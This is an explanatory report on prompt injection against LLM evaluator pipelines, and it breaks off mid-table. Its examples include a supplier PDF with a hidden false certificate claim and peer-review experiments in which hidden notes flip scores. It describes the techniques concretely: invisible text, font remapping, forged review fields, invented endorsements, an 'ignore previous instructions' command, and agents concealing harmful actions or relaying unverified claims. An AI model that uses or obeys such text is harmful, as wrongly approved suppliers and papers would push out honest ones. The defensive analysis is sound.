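# How external documents can redirect multi-agent LLM systems that make high-stakes decisions without human validation

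## How a document can steer the system that judges it

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is a weakness of software built on large language models (LLMs), programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Such software combines its developer's instructions and outside material into one input, so someone who writes the outside material can influence the result by including text that changes what the model does. The weakness matters most when the model's output is itself a decision, such as which applicant gets an interview, which paper a conference accepts, or which supplier a company may pay.

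Language models already help assess job applications and academic papers. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names Greenhouse and Lever as commercial recruitment systems that use AI analysis of résumés to help filter candidates. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) describes how the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence now adds an AI-written review to every paper submitted to its conference. Those reviews carry no scores, and people make the final decision. But a system of several models can read a document, judge it and act on the judgment in one run, without a person approving the decision.

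### Agents, evaluators and the human check

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state between steps and uses tools to change its surroundings, for example by writing to a database. In a multi-agent system, several agents with separate roles pass messages or results to one another. An orchestrator divides the work among other agents, called sub-agents, and combines their results. Sub-agents are often cheaper and weaker models. An evaluator is any model or agent that outputs an approval, a score or a ranking.

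Human validation means a check by a person who can see the evidence and stop the decision before it takes effect. This definition excludes a manager who receives only the final score, because they cannot see the evidence, and an auditor who samples last quarter's approvals, because they see the evidence too late to stop the decisions.

A decision is high-stakes if the person judged could lose a lot, if it is hard to reverse, or if the system makes it in large numbers. A single refusal at the first stage of a job search may do little harm, but a screening system that issues thousands of refusals a week can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

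### A supplier's PDF, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a company that buys laboratory equipment lets a multi-agent system decide which suppliers go on its approved list. Each supplier applies by sending one PDF with its prices, delivery times and certificates. The company approves any supplier that scores at least 70 out of 100 and holds a valid safety certificate. Page 6 of one supplier's PDF shows a safety certificate that expired in March.

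Software first turns the PDF into plain text. The reader agent receives that text with an instruction to extract the price, the delivery time and the status of each certificate, and returns a short record. The scoring agent receives the record and the company's scoring criteria, but never the PDF. The compliance agent works from the same record and the company's list of requirements. The orchestrator then takes the score and the compliance result, applies the company's rule and calls the tool that enters the verdict in the supplier list.

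Now suppose the supplier has added a line that a person can't see on the page but the extraction software picks up. According to this line, the issuing body renewed the certificate in April and has confirmed the renewal. Both claims are false. The line does not contradict page 6, since a certificate can expire in March and be renewed in April. If the reader agent accepts the line, which a real model may or may not do, the run goes as follows.

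| Agent | What it receives | Output for the clean PDF | Output for the PDF with the added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader agent | Operator's instruction, text of the PDF | "Safety certificate: expired in March" | "Safety certificate: valid, renewed in April" |
| Scoring agent | Record, scoring criteria | 74 | 81 |
| Compliance agent | Record, list of requirements | Fail | Pass |
| Orchestrator | Score, compliance result | Rejection | Approval |

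The added text changed the verdict's category, which makes this a decision flip. The scoring agent, the compliance agent and the orchestrator all correctly processed what they received. The failure occurred at the reader agent's output. The reader agent took the claim about April from a block of text that the prompt could at least label as a supplier's document, and restated it in its own words in a certificate status field. The other agents then received the supplier's assertion as a finding from the company's own system. The claim's provenance was lost because the record does not show who wrote it or that it appears nowhere on the visible page.

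Chu describes the general fault behind this, which is that most implementations treat text from the environment as if it deserved high trust. Authority in a deployment is normally assumed to run from the developer through the operator and the user down to the environment, which includes every outside document. Yet tool outputs typically re-enter an agent's context with no mark of how far to trust them. The same fault recurs between agents, which tend to trust messages from their peers based on role or rank.

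Giving the compliance agent the PDF as well would not repair the system if that agent receives the same extracted text, because both agents would then be relying on the same false line. Checking the line against the image of page 6 or the issuing body's own register would add evidence that the hidden text does not affect.

The supplier could also hide text that makes the reader agent leave out information it would otherwise include. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of compliance documents that models write from source files, tests this kind of attack, among others. Here, the reader agent's record would have no entry for the certificate. The gap would show in a form with a compulsory certificate field, but probably not in a free-text summary.

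Monitoring the agents' actions would not help much here either. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) separates injections that add, remove or reorder an agent's actions from injections that change only the data in them, such as a recipient or an amount. In the purchasing example, all four agents ran in their usual order and the orchestrator called its usual tool, so a log of the steps would match that of any honest application except for one value.

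Human validation would belong between the orchestrator's verdict and its entry in the supplier list. A purchasing officer who compared page 6 of the PDF with the record would see "expired" on the page and "valid" in the record. The officer could not detect this mismatch from the score of 81 and the word "pass" alone.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from text

The purchasing example used a false statement. The supplier could also have hidden an order, such as a command to give this application the highest score. A supplier's order has no authority in the company's purchasing system, and it would have no effect in most conventional software. It can affect an LLM system, and the way researchers first described the problem helps explain why.

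Early work on prompt injection looked at users who typed hostile text into an application. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with the first academic treatment of this direct form. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first fully described indirect prompt injection, in which text placed in outside content makes a model that reads it depart from the task its operator set. They argued that retrieving outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, and that processing such text resembles running a stranger's code. They attacked mock applications they had built on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, as well as Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, through a browser sidebar that could read the open page. Instructions in comments in the page's source, which the browser does not display, could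 steer the assistant's answers.

These demonstrations used 2023 systems, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds against current models. Even then, injections against a code-completion tool worked in small examples but lost much of their effect in larger programs. But Greshake and colleagues also named automated data-processing pipelines with little oversight as likely targets, and the purchasing system fits that description.

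In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command in SQL, the language used to query databases, into an ordinary form field, and the database runs it. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database engine cannot interpret the data as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that instructions, web pages, emails and tool outputs deserve different levels of trust, but the software joins them into one sequence of tokens, and the same layers of the network process all of it.

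Developers wrap outside text in tags that mark it as tool output, and they train models to give such text less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activity to identify which source the model assigned to a piece of text. They found that style outweighed the tag, so text that sounded like a user's request registered mostly as a user's request even when it was tagged as tool output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary.

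A model does not obey every order it reads. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between the presence of an injection and its success, and injections that are present can rarely succeed. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a plain false command to upload a secret file. Most models complied in 0 to 2% of attempts, though one small model complied in 26%.

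It is unclear how far that reassurance applies to evaluators. Ye and colleagues think current models resist largely because they have learned to recognise familiar attacks, and a request to send away secret files is among the most familiar. A high score for a supplier is an ordinary output of a scoring agent, so a model may well have less to recognise in an attack that asks for one, though the file-upload test cannot show whether it does.

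David C suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without its privileges can induce to act on their behalf. The purchasing orchestrator fits the description well, since it has permission to write to the supplier list, which the supplier lacks.

### The page a person sees and the text a model receives

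A person who opens a PDF sees a drawn page, while a model often receives text that a program has extracted from the file. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that the PDF format deliberately separates drawing from text extraction, because search, copying and accessibility software need text that does not depend on the shapes on the page. The standard does not require the extracted text to match the drawn page, since it predates the use of PDFs as input for language models.

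Liu and Ming formally define when the text extracted from a document agrees with what a person sees. Let V(D) be the set of claims that a person can see in document D, and let Xₑ(D) be the set of claims in the text that extraction program e recovers from D. A claim is material if it affects the outcome of the task. Extraction is sound if Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it, and complete if Xₑ(D) includes every material claim in V(D). The supplier's hidden line makes extraction unsound because the April renewal is in Xₑ(D) but not in V(D).

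The text a machine extracts from a document can differ from what a person sees on the page. Text can match the colour of its background, be too small to read, or lie outside the visible area or behind another element. It can also sit in metadata, the information a file carries about itself. A font can link the characters a machine reads to the shapes of different characters, a method that *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used to make an instruction look like a harmless notice. Even without hidden words, a program extracting text from a page with columns may recover the words in a different order and so attach a figure to the wrong label.

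In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested seven commercial LLM services with documents built around 25 such gaps. They planted false claims and answers in the documents, but no commands, and counted a gap as exposed if the planted content appeared in the service's answer in at least one of ten attempts. Each service had between 12 and 21 exposed gaps. One success in ten is a low threshold, and most of the exposed gaps exceeded it by a wide margin. The planted content appeared in at least eight of ten attempts for 65 of the 69 exposed combinations of gap and service in the summary tests, and for 96 of the 100 in the question-answering tests. When Liu and Ming removed the gaps but kept the visible text and the prompts, no service produced the planted content in 1,260 runs.

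The differences depended mainly on the software that prepares the document, rather than on the model. If a company tests a model through one route and deploys it through another, the test results may therefore not apply to the deployed system. Some services give the model images of the pages instead of extracted text, so it sees roughly what a person would see. But on one commercial website, hidden content reached the model from longer PDFs and not from short ones, possibly because the service switched to text extraction for longer files.

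Extraction also destroys evidence that text was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that turning a PDF into plain text can discard positions, fonts and the instructions for drawing each passage. The hidden line about the certificate is unremarkable as a sentence. It is suspicious because nobody could see it, and the plain text does not show that. The problem is older than language models, and *CrackedPDFs* traces it to PDF Mirage, an earlier attack that showed people one text and online services another. It also occurs on the public web, where *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found about 70% of injected instructions in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and metadata.

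Hiding the text, however, only helps against a human reader. If no one opens the PDF before the approval takes effect, the supplier could print the false line in ordinary type on page 40 with little added risk, except that a later audit would find it more easily.

### Orders and false facts

A supplier might plant either a command or a false statement, and the two work differently. Instruction injection is inserted text that tells the model what to do. Data injection supplies false or hidden content for the model to use, without giving an order. Zhang and colleagues illustrate both with examples from real résumés. One résumé had an instruction to the screening model at the foot of the page, in type about one point high. In another, the applicant had added a list of skills in the same colour as the background. The list changes what the résumé appears to contain, and a model that ranks candidates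 by their skills will count the hidden ones as part of its normal work.

Hidden text in a document can change an AI assistant's output even when the assistant does not visibly obey the commands in that text. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex two PDF versions of an algebra quiz and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both versions showed the same five problems on the page, but the text layer of one also contained an ordinary sixth problem and commands addressed to AI solvers, including a request to identify themselves. Neither assistant visibly carried out the commands, but both solved the sixth problem and remarked that it was not on the printed page. Howard recorded one run per assistant and version, four answer sheets in all, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

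The assistants' remarks would have been useful to a teacher who read the answer sheets. In the purchasing system, a similar remark from the reader agent would go to the scoring and compliance agents, but only if the record had a field for it.

Strictly speaking, the sixth problem falls between the two categories, since an exercise in a quiz is also a request. A false certificate date is a clearer example of data injection and is harder to defend against. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, current defences all expect the attacker to issue a command, which they try to isolate or flag, but a false date contains no command. Data injection does not always work, however. The same paper cites a test by Thornton (2026) in which planted comments claimed that a piece of code had already passed an audit, and the comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review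 models. A code-review model can inspect the code itself, whereas the purchasing system's compliance agent sees only a record of the certificate. That difference may matter more than the wording of the claim, though Thornton's test did not compare the two situations.

Data injection can look like an honest error. A supplier's clerk who types the wrong expiry date produces the same wrong record as a supplier who plants one, and scanning or layout software can leave invisible text in a file without anyone intending it. Zhang and colleagues' detection method therefore asks a model to separate attempts at manipulation from accidental artefacts. Clerical errors sometimes help the supplier and sometimes hurt it, but planted errors always help whoever planted them, so the company cannot expect the planted ones to cancel out over many applications.

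A lie in the visible text on page 6 is ordinary fraud, which a human purchasing officer would also face.

### What the attacker controls

The supplier in the example controls only one document. It cannot see the agents' instructions, choose the models, change the scoring criteria or read the messages between agents. Zhang and colleagues assume the same of a dishonest job applicant, who knows that employers use automated screening but cannot observe or query the particular system. Liu and Ming similarly assume that the attacker controls an invoice, contract or compliance submission, while the recipient sets the task.

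The supplier differs from a malicious user, who types into the system directly and can adjust each attempt after seeing the reply. Chu classes malicious users as semi-trusted parties, who have legitimate but limited access, and puts attackers who compromise a system's models or tools in a separate category. The supplier is an external attacker, who has no access and can only put content where the system will read it.

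The attacking supplier learns whether the company approved it and perhaps little more. It can test its attack on public models and extraction software, but it does not know which of them the company uses. Its PDF is still sure to reach the reader agent, because the company asked for the document and built the agent to process whatever arrives.

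## Why removing the human check raises the expected loss

The argument for keeping a purchasing officer in the purchasing system has four premises: outsiders write the documents the system judges, some text in a document can change the verdict, later agents rely on what earlier agents pass on, and nothing outside the system stops a wrong verdict before it takes effect. If all four hold, some manipulated documents will lead to wrong decisions that an officer might have caught.

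### How well the premises hold

When an organisation judges applications, papers or bids, outsiders write the input by design. The purchasing company could take certificate dates from the issuing body's register, but only the supplier can provide prices and delivery times.

Some text may always be able to change the system's verdict. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches, even with parameterised queries as a remedy, and language models have no equivalent remedy. He therefore advises designers to limit what a successful attack can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he concludes, the system may not be a good use for an LLM.

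This is an argument against guarantees, and it is compatible with a very low success rate. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, when its strongest safeguards were on. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the zero successes with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 2% of scenarios. One of the safeguards also blocks dangerous tool calls, and it would block little in the purchasing system, where entering an approval is the orchestrator's normal job.

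Earlier models failed more often. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Every model failed, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so these rates probably overstate what an outsider like the supplier could achieve.

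In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested whether later agents rely on earlier ones. In their pipeline, a researcher agent retrieves documents, a validator approves or blocks a task, and an executor acts on the approval. They replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. When there were no further controls, the executor carried out the unsafe action in every trial. This result measures the executor's trust in the validator, but it does not show how often a document could corrupt a validator, because the experimenters forged the approvals themselves.

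When a retrieved document contained a forged approval, the validator approved no unsafe tasks. But it treated the forgery as suspicious and blocked about 59% of the legitimate tasks, the opposite of what the injected text asked for. Someone who could add text to a source about a rival might use this to get legitimate tasks involving that rival blocked. The experiment used a single model, so other validators may react differently.

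Anthropic's system card gives another reason to expect agents to rely on each other. It mentions internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that when Opus 5 directs other agents, it can relay their claims without verifying them.

A control outside the agents can be automatic. Safin and colleagues added a fixed policy that compared each proposed action with a list of permitted ones, and it let no unsafe action through, even with the forged approvals. The same policy would not have stopped the false approval in the purchasing example, because the orchestrator has permission to approve suppliers. A rule that checked the certificate date would also fail if it took the date from the reader agent's record, because that date was false. An automatic control would help in this case only if it had evidence written by someone other than the supplier.

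### A simple model of the loss

A short formula gives the expected number of wrong decisions:

Expected wrong decisions = N × a × s × (1 − h)

Suppose a system judges 10,000 documents, 1% of them contain an injection (about the share Zhang and colleagues measured in résumés), and 40% of those injections turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Then 100 documents contain an injection, and they produce 40 wrong verdicts. All 40 take effect if there is no human check, but only 20 do if a person catches half of them in time.

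Expected loss is the probability of a wrong decision multiplied by the average loss it causes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) puts hiring systems in a tier where harm is significant but recoverable, and healthcare and legal systems in a tier where it is irreversible. A later audit can therefore reduce the harm from a mistake much more in hiring than in healthcare or law.

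Removing the human check multiplies the expected loss by 1/(1 − h), where h is the fraction of wrong verdicts the person caught. The loss doubles if the person caught half of them and rises tenfold if the person caught 90%, but it grows by only about 5% if the person caught one in twenty.

The result is just as sensitive to s. In a general injection benchmark that Anthropic reports, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, the same 10,000 documents would produce 0.2 wrong decisions, or one for every 50,000 documents, and few companies would hire an officer to prevent so few errors. But the injections in such tests mostly try to trigger harmful actions, and models may be worse at resisting a request for a higher score.

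The check also costs money. In the 40% example, an officer who reviews all 10,000 applications catches 20 manipulated ones, or one per 500 reviews. At six minutes a review, each catch takes 50 hours of work. If the company approves 2,000 suppliers and the officer reviews only those, each catch takes ten hours, but the officer misses any wrongful rejections. Officers also catch honest errors, which the formula leaves out, so the real benefit is larger than calculated here.

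The formula also holds a and s constant, but removing the check may increase both. More suppliers may try an injection if they know that nobody reads the files, and they can word the injection more bluntly. If the share of injected documents doubled after the company dismissed its officer, the expected number of wrong decisions would rise from 20 to 80 instead of to 40.

### Several agents and shared mistakes

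Adding agents can make an attack easier or harder, depending on how the system combines their outputs. Suppose an application has six attachments, a separate agent reads each one, and a false entry from any agent makes the record wrong. If each agent fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If the agents always failed together, the chance would be 5%.

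When an attack must get past every agent, shared failures make it more likely to succeed. If three checkers each miss 20% of injections independently, 0.8% (0.2³) get past all three. If the checkers have the same blind spot, up to 20% may get past all three, and at that limit the second and third checkers catch nothing that the first missed.

Current models share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better and compared their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one, so mixing providers did not help much.

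Suppose the three checkers in the example behave as a single checker on 56% of documents and independently on the rest, which produces that correlation of 0.56. About 12% of injections then get past all three, roughly fourteen times the figure for independent checkers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the same problem as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

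where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges provided about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

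Voting cannot recover information that most of the voters lack. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that an error shared by all the judges moves the average score without creating any disagreement, so the scores alone cannot reveal it.

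None of these tests involved an attacker, but successful attacks can also carry over between models. When Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, the attacks succeeded 44 to 81% of the time. None of the tested attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5.

Mixing strong and weak models gives a company limited protection against attacks, because an attacker who can beat the strongest judge has a good chance of beating the weaker ones with the same text. A mixed panel does provide more independent evidence about ordinary questions, since Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones.

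In the purchasing system, the scoring and compliance agents both rely on the reader agent's record, so they would fail together even if they had entirely different weaknesses.

### Repeated attempts

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Measured success rates also rise with repeated attempts, but more slowly than this formula predicts. The table compares the predicted and measured rates, using Anthropic's results and an older result for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

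| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, general benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, no added safeguards | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | 67% of scenarios | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |

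The gap arises because targets differ widely, which an average doesn't show. In the coding test, all the successes came from 13 of the 40 scenarios, and the other 27 withstood all 200 attempts. An attacker may therefore succeed within a few tries against a vulnerable system but never succeed against a resistant one.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot practise on the system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. David C also expects attackers to need several tries and recommends that operators look for failed tool calls as an early sign. But a failed injection in the purchasing system would not cause a failed tool call. The supplier would receive an ordinary rejection, and the log would look normal.

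The purchasing company also wouldn't see the supplier's tests on public models, which the supplier can repeat hundreds of times at little cost. These tests can't fully predict how the company's own system will respond, but the transfer results suggest that a text that works on several strong models has a reasonable chance of working on another.

### What else changes when nobody looks

Syed and colleagues define agentic systems partly by how rarely people oversee them compared with how often they act, and warn that an agent can repeat or compound an error before a person notices. An officer who handles 30 applications a day and is fooled by a new trick will approve a few bad suppliers before a colleague objects, whereas an automated system might process all 10,000 applications before anyone receives the first complaint.

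The same weakness can affect every organisation that uses a model. In the competition, one template that presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel worked, with small changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors and named hiring among the areas this affects. The formula's average of 40 wrong decisions can therefore be misleading. If all 100 injected documents used the same template, the number of changed verdicts might be close to zero or close to 100, and the company would not know which until afterwards.

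An attacker's task is also easier when nobody reads the agent's final reply, because the harmful action doesn't have to be hidden there. To win in the competition, participants usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user in that reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% of attempts met every condition. The 16% rate is the relevant one for a system whose final reply nobody reads.

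Some of the harm falls on suppliers whose documents contained nothing unusual. If the company approves every supplier that meets its standard, a false approval mainly hurts the company. But if it has only ten places, a supplier that cheats its way into the top ten pushes out an honest one. Each changed verdict then causes both a wrongful approval and a wrongful rejection. The rejection is hard to discover because the honest supplier's file is in order and its score is correct, so an appeal would reveal nothing unless someone also examined the cheating supplier's PDF.

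### People can be deceived too

The formula compares an automated system with and without a human check. It does not compare automation with purchasing officers, who accept forged certificates, overlook expiry dates and sometimes take bribes. Replacing a careless or corrupt officer with a language model may reduce wrong decisions overall, so a company deciding whether to automate at all would also have to count the mistakes its officers make now.

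A person who judges no better than the model can still be a useful check if the two make different mistakes. An officer who looks at page 6 cannot be misled by text that does not appear on it. People also seem to share fewer errors with one another than models do. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten human annotators provides 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for his nine models. However, he drew the human labels for each item at random from a large pool, which hides any habits that particular people share. Colleagues who trained in the same office may be less independent than his estimate suggests.

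Bribery is also hard to scale. To corrupt twenty companies, a supplier has to approach and pay at least one officer in each, and any of them could report it. But the supplier can copy a hidden line of text into twenty PDFs at no extra cost, without relying on anyone inside the companies to keep quiet.

The threat of being dismissed by an employer or punished by a court gives officers a reason to refuse bribes, but it does not deter a model. With an automated system, however, a company can store every input, rerun a suspicious document with the hidden text removed, and correct the fault for all later cases at once. It can only do this if it has kept the original PDF as well as the extracted text, and if someone has a reason to investigate.

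A person can also approve decisions without really checking them. Syed and colleagues list two problems with systems that keep a person involved: approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that reduce a complicated operation to a label such as "Update customer record". Its catalogue of threats came partly from a generative model, and it does not measure how common such screens are. If an officer sees only "81, pass" and a button, removing that officer would barely change the number of wrong decisions.

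## Experiments on a single model that scores or ranks documents

In the purchasing example, the supplier's hidden line raised its score from 74 to 81, but both numbers are hypothetical. To measure how large such shifts are in practice, researchers have a model judge the same document twice, once unchanged and once with added text. Most use academic papers, because two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, publish submissions with their human reviews.

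### One document, judged twice

Researchers run the model twice with the same instructions and document, including the added text in only one run. The simplest measure is the score change, which is the score with the text minus the score without it. A decision flip also depends on the acceptance threshold. If acceptance starts at 6, a rise from 5 to 6 turns a rejection into an acceptance, but a larger rise from 3 to 5 does not. For rankings, researchers use the rank gain, which is the rank without the text minus the rank with it. A candidate who moves from eighth place to third has a gain of five.

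An attack's success rate depends heavily on which documents it is calculated over. Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 clean papers, then accepts 90 of them, including the original 60, when they contain injected text. The acceptance rate has risen by 30 percentage points, but 75% of the rejections (30 of 40) have become acceptances. Both measures are valid, and published results use both.

Scores also vary by chance, and a model can give the same paper a 5 on one reading and a 6 on the next. Counting only the increases will therefore count some of this variation as successful attacks. This matters little when scores rise for 70% of papers, but it could explain a good part of the result when they rise for only 10%.

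### A friendly note before the title

Authors had already hidden commands to AI reviewers in real manuscripts. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested whether such commands work by giving ten models 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, with a short note before each paper's text. The positive version of the note called the paper really good and asked for high scores, and the negative version did the opposite. A rating of 6 or more counted as acceptance.

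Without a note, GPT-5-mini accepted 54% of the papers and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 94%. Both models accepted all of the papers with the positive note and none with the negative one.

Keuper told every model that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions, yet six of the ten models accepted at least 85% of the unaltered papers. Only 43% of the human reviewers' ratings favoured acceptance. These six models rejected so few papers that a positive note could hardly raise their acceptance rates, so the effect of the negative note is a better measure of how much control the text had.

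A lenient evaluator can therefore look safe in a test that counts only the approvals that an injection adds. The model makes few correct rejections that an injection could reverse, so s is small in the earlier formula for expected wrong decisions. But the model also approves many weak documents without any attack.

Three of the ten models, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, barely reacted to either note. In 56 to 70% of their reviews, they also gave ratings that are not on the ICLR form's six-value scale, such as 4, which would make them poor evaluators even without an attack. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is an exception, because it gave invalid ratings just as often but its acceptance rate still dropped from 98% to 47% after the negative note.

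The injected notes changed the ratings much more than they changed the summaries. Keuper compared the meaning of the written reviews numerically and found that the notes had little effect on the summary of each paper but shifted the listed strengths and weaknesses. An agent that received only the summary would have no sign that the rating had changed.

In *Invisible Text Injection*, a May 2025 experiment on medical peer review, hidden text also significantly impaired models' ability to detect scientific flaws. The experiment tested three models with three reviewing prompts and four versions of a manuscript, each with and without hidden text. Someone relying on such a review would lack the information needed to question its score.

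### Fifteen strategies and a stricter form

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, made acceptance harder. The 13 models scored each paper from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, for a maximum of 35, and a paper needed at least 21 for a weak acceptance. The instructions told the models to treat rejection as the default and to subtract half a point from their initial scores. The injected text was in the bottom corner of the last page, in white one-point type.

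The team tried 15 strategies, adapted from known ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. Some disguised the command, for example with deliberate misspellings or symbols. Some presented the review as a different job, such as testing an output format or logging a record containing full marks. Others supplied false support for the paper, including invented studies and endorsements. Many of the texts imitated the structure of the review form, so the model could fill in the attacker's answers as if they were its own output.

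The largest effect was on Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, where a disguised command raised acceptance by 86.26%. The paper's abstract calls this a decision flip rate, but its results table describes it as an increase in the acceptance rate. Most of the figures for commercial models in that table are 0, 2 or 4, and one paper in a set of 50 is 2%. The figures therefore appear to be percentage points of the whole set, after subtracting any papers that moved the other way. They may include papers that moved up from "borderline" as well as from "reject".

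Even on that reading, the attack controlled the model's decisions almost completely. Mistral Small could have accepted at most 14% of the papers before the attack. The 200 documents included 125 papers that human reviewers had rejected and 30 empty conference templates, so the attack must have won undeserved acceptances for well over half of the set. In one run, the model gave 35 out of 35 to a template with no research in it and praised its "flawless" empirical validation.

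Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same template and hidden text, refused to produce a score on the grounds that the document was a formatting guide. Sahoo and colleagues count a refusal as a failed attack, which is reasonable in an experiment, but an unattended system would still need a rule for documents that receive no score.

Among the false claims, specific evidence raised acceptance much more than general praise. An invented meta-analysis that endorsed the paper's dataset raised acceptance by 69 points with Gemma 3, 54 points with Falcon 3 and 39 points with DeepSeek-R1. A claim that earlier reviewers had unanimously praised the work raised it by only 3 points with Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, and lowered it by 20 points with Falcon 3. The comparison is loose because the two texts differ in more than their type of claim, but it suggests that the supplier in the purchasing example would gain more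 by inventing a renewal by a named body than by boasting about its reputation.

Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, raised scores by about 7.2 points under many different attack strategies. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as a collapse into a default answer. The result also raises a question about the whole design, because the model may have been responding to any unexpected text at the end of the file rather than to the attack. A comparison with harmless added text, such as a copyright notice, would test this.

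The commercial models were much more resistant. GPT-5's acceptance rate did not change under any of the 15 strategies, and its average score hardly rose. GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate did not change either, but two strategies raised its average score by 1.8 and 1.6 points out of 35. However, the commercial models read only 50 documents each, to limit costs. Seeing no changes in 50 documents is statistically compatible with a strategy that changes the decision on nearly 6% of documents.

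Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most affected commercial model. Its acceptance rate rose by 13 points when a text cast the reviewer as the keeper of an arcane vault and used symbols in place of the scores. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a model trained to work through complicated instructions may be more susceptible to attacks that resemble puzzles. Keuper suspects something similar about instruction-following, but neither idea explains why GPT-5, which is also good at complicated instructions, resisted. Training against such attacks may matter more than general ability, though these experiments can't separate the two.

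### Low-scoring papers and the choice of threshold

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested 12 models on 898 papers, using a single command to ignore previous instructions and give only a positive review. The command was at the top of the page, disguised by the altered font described earlier. The main measure was the share of papers scoring below 8 without the command that scored 8 or more with it. The table gives this share for ten of the models.

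| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
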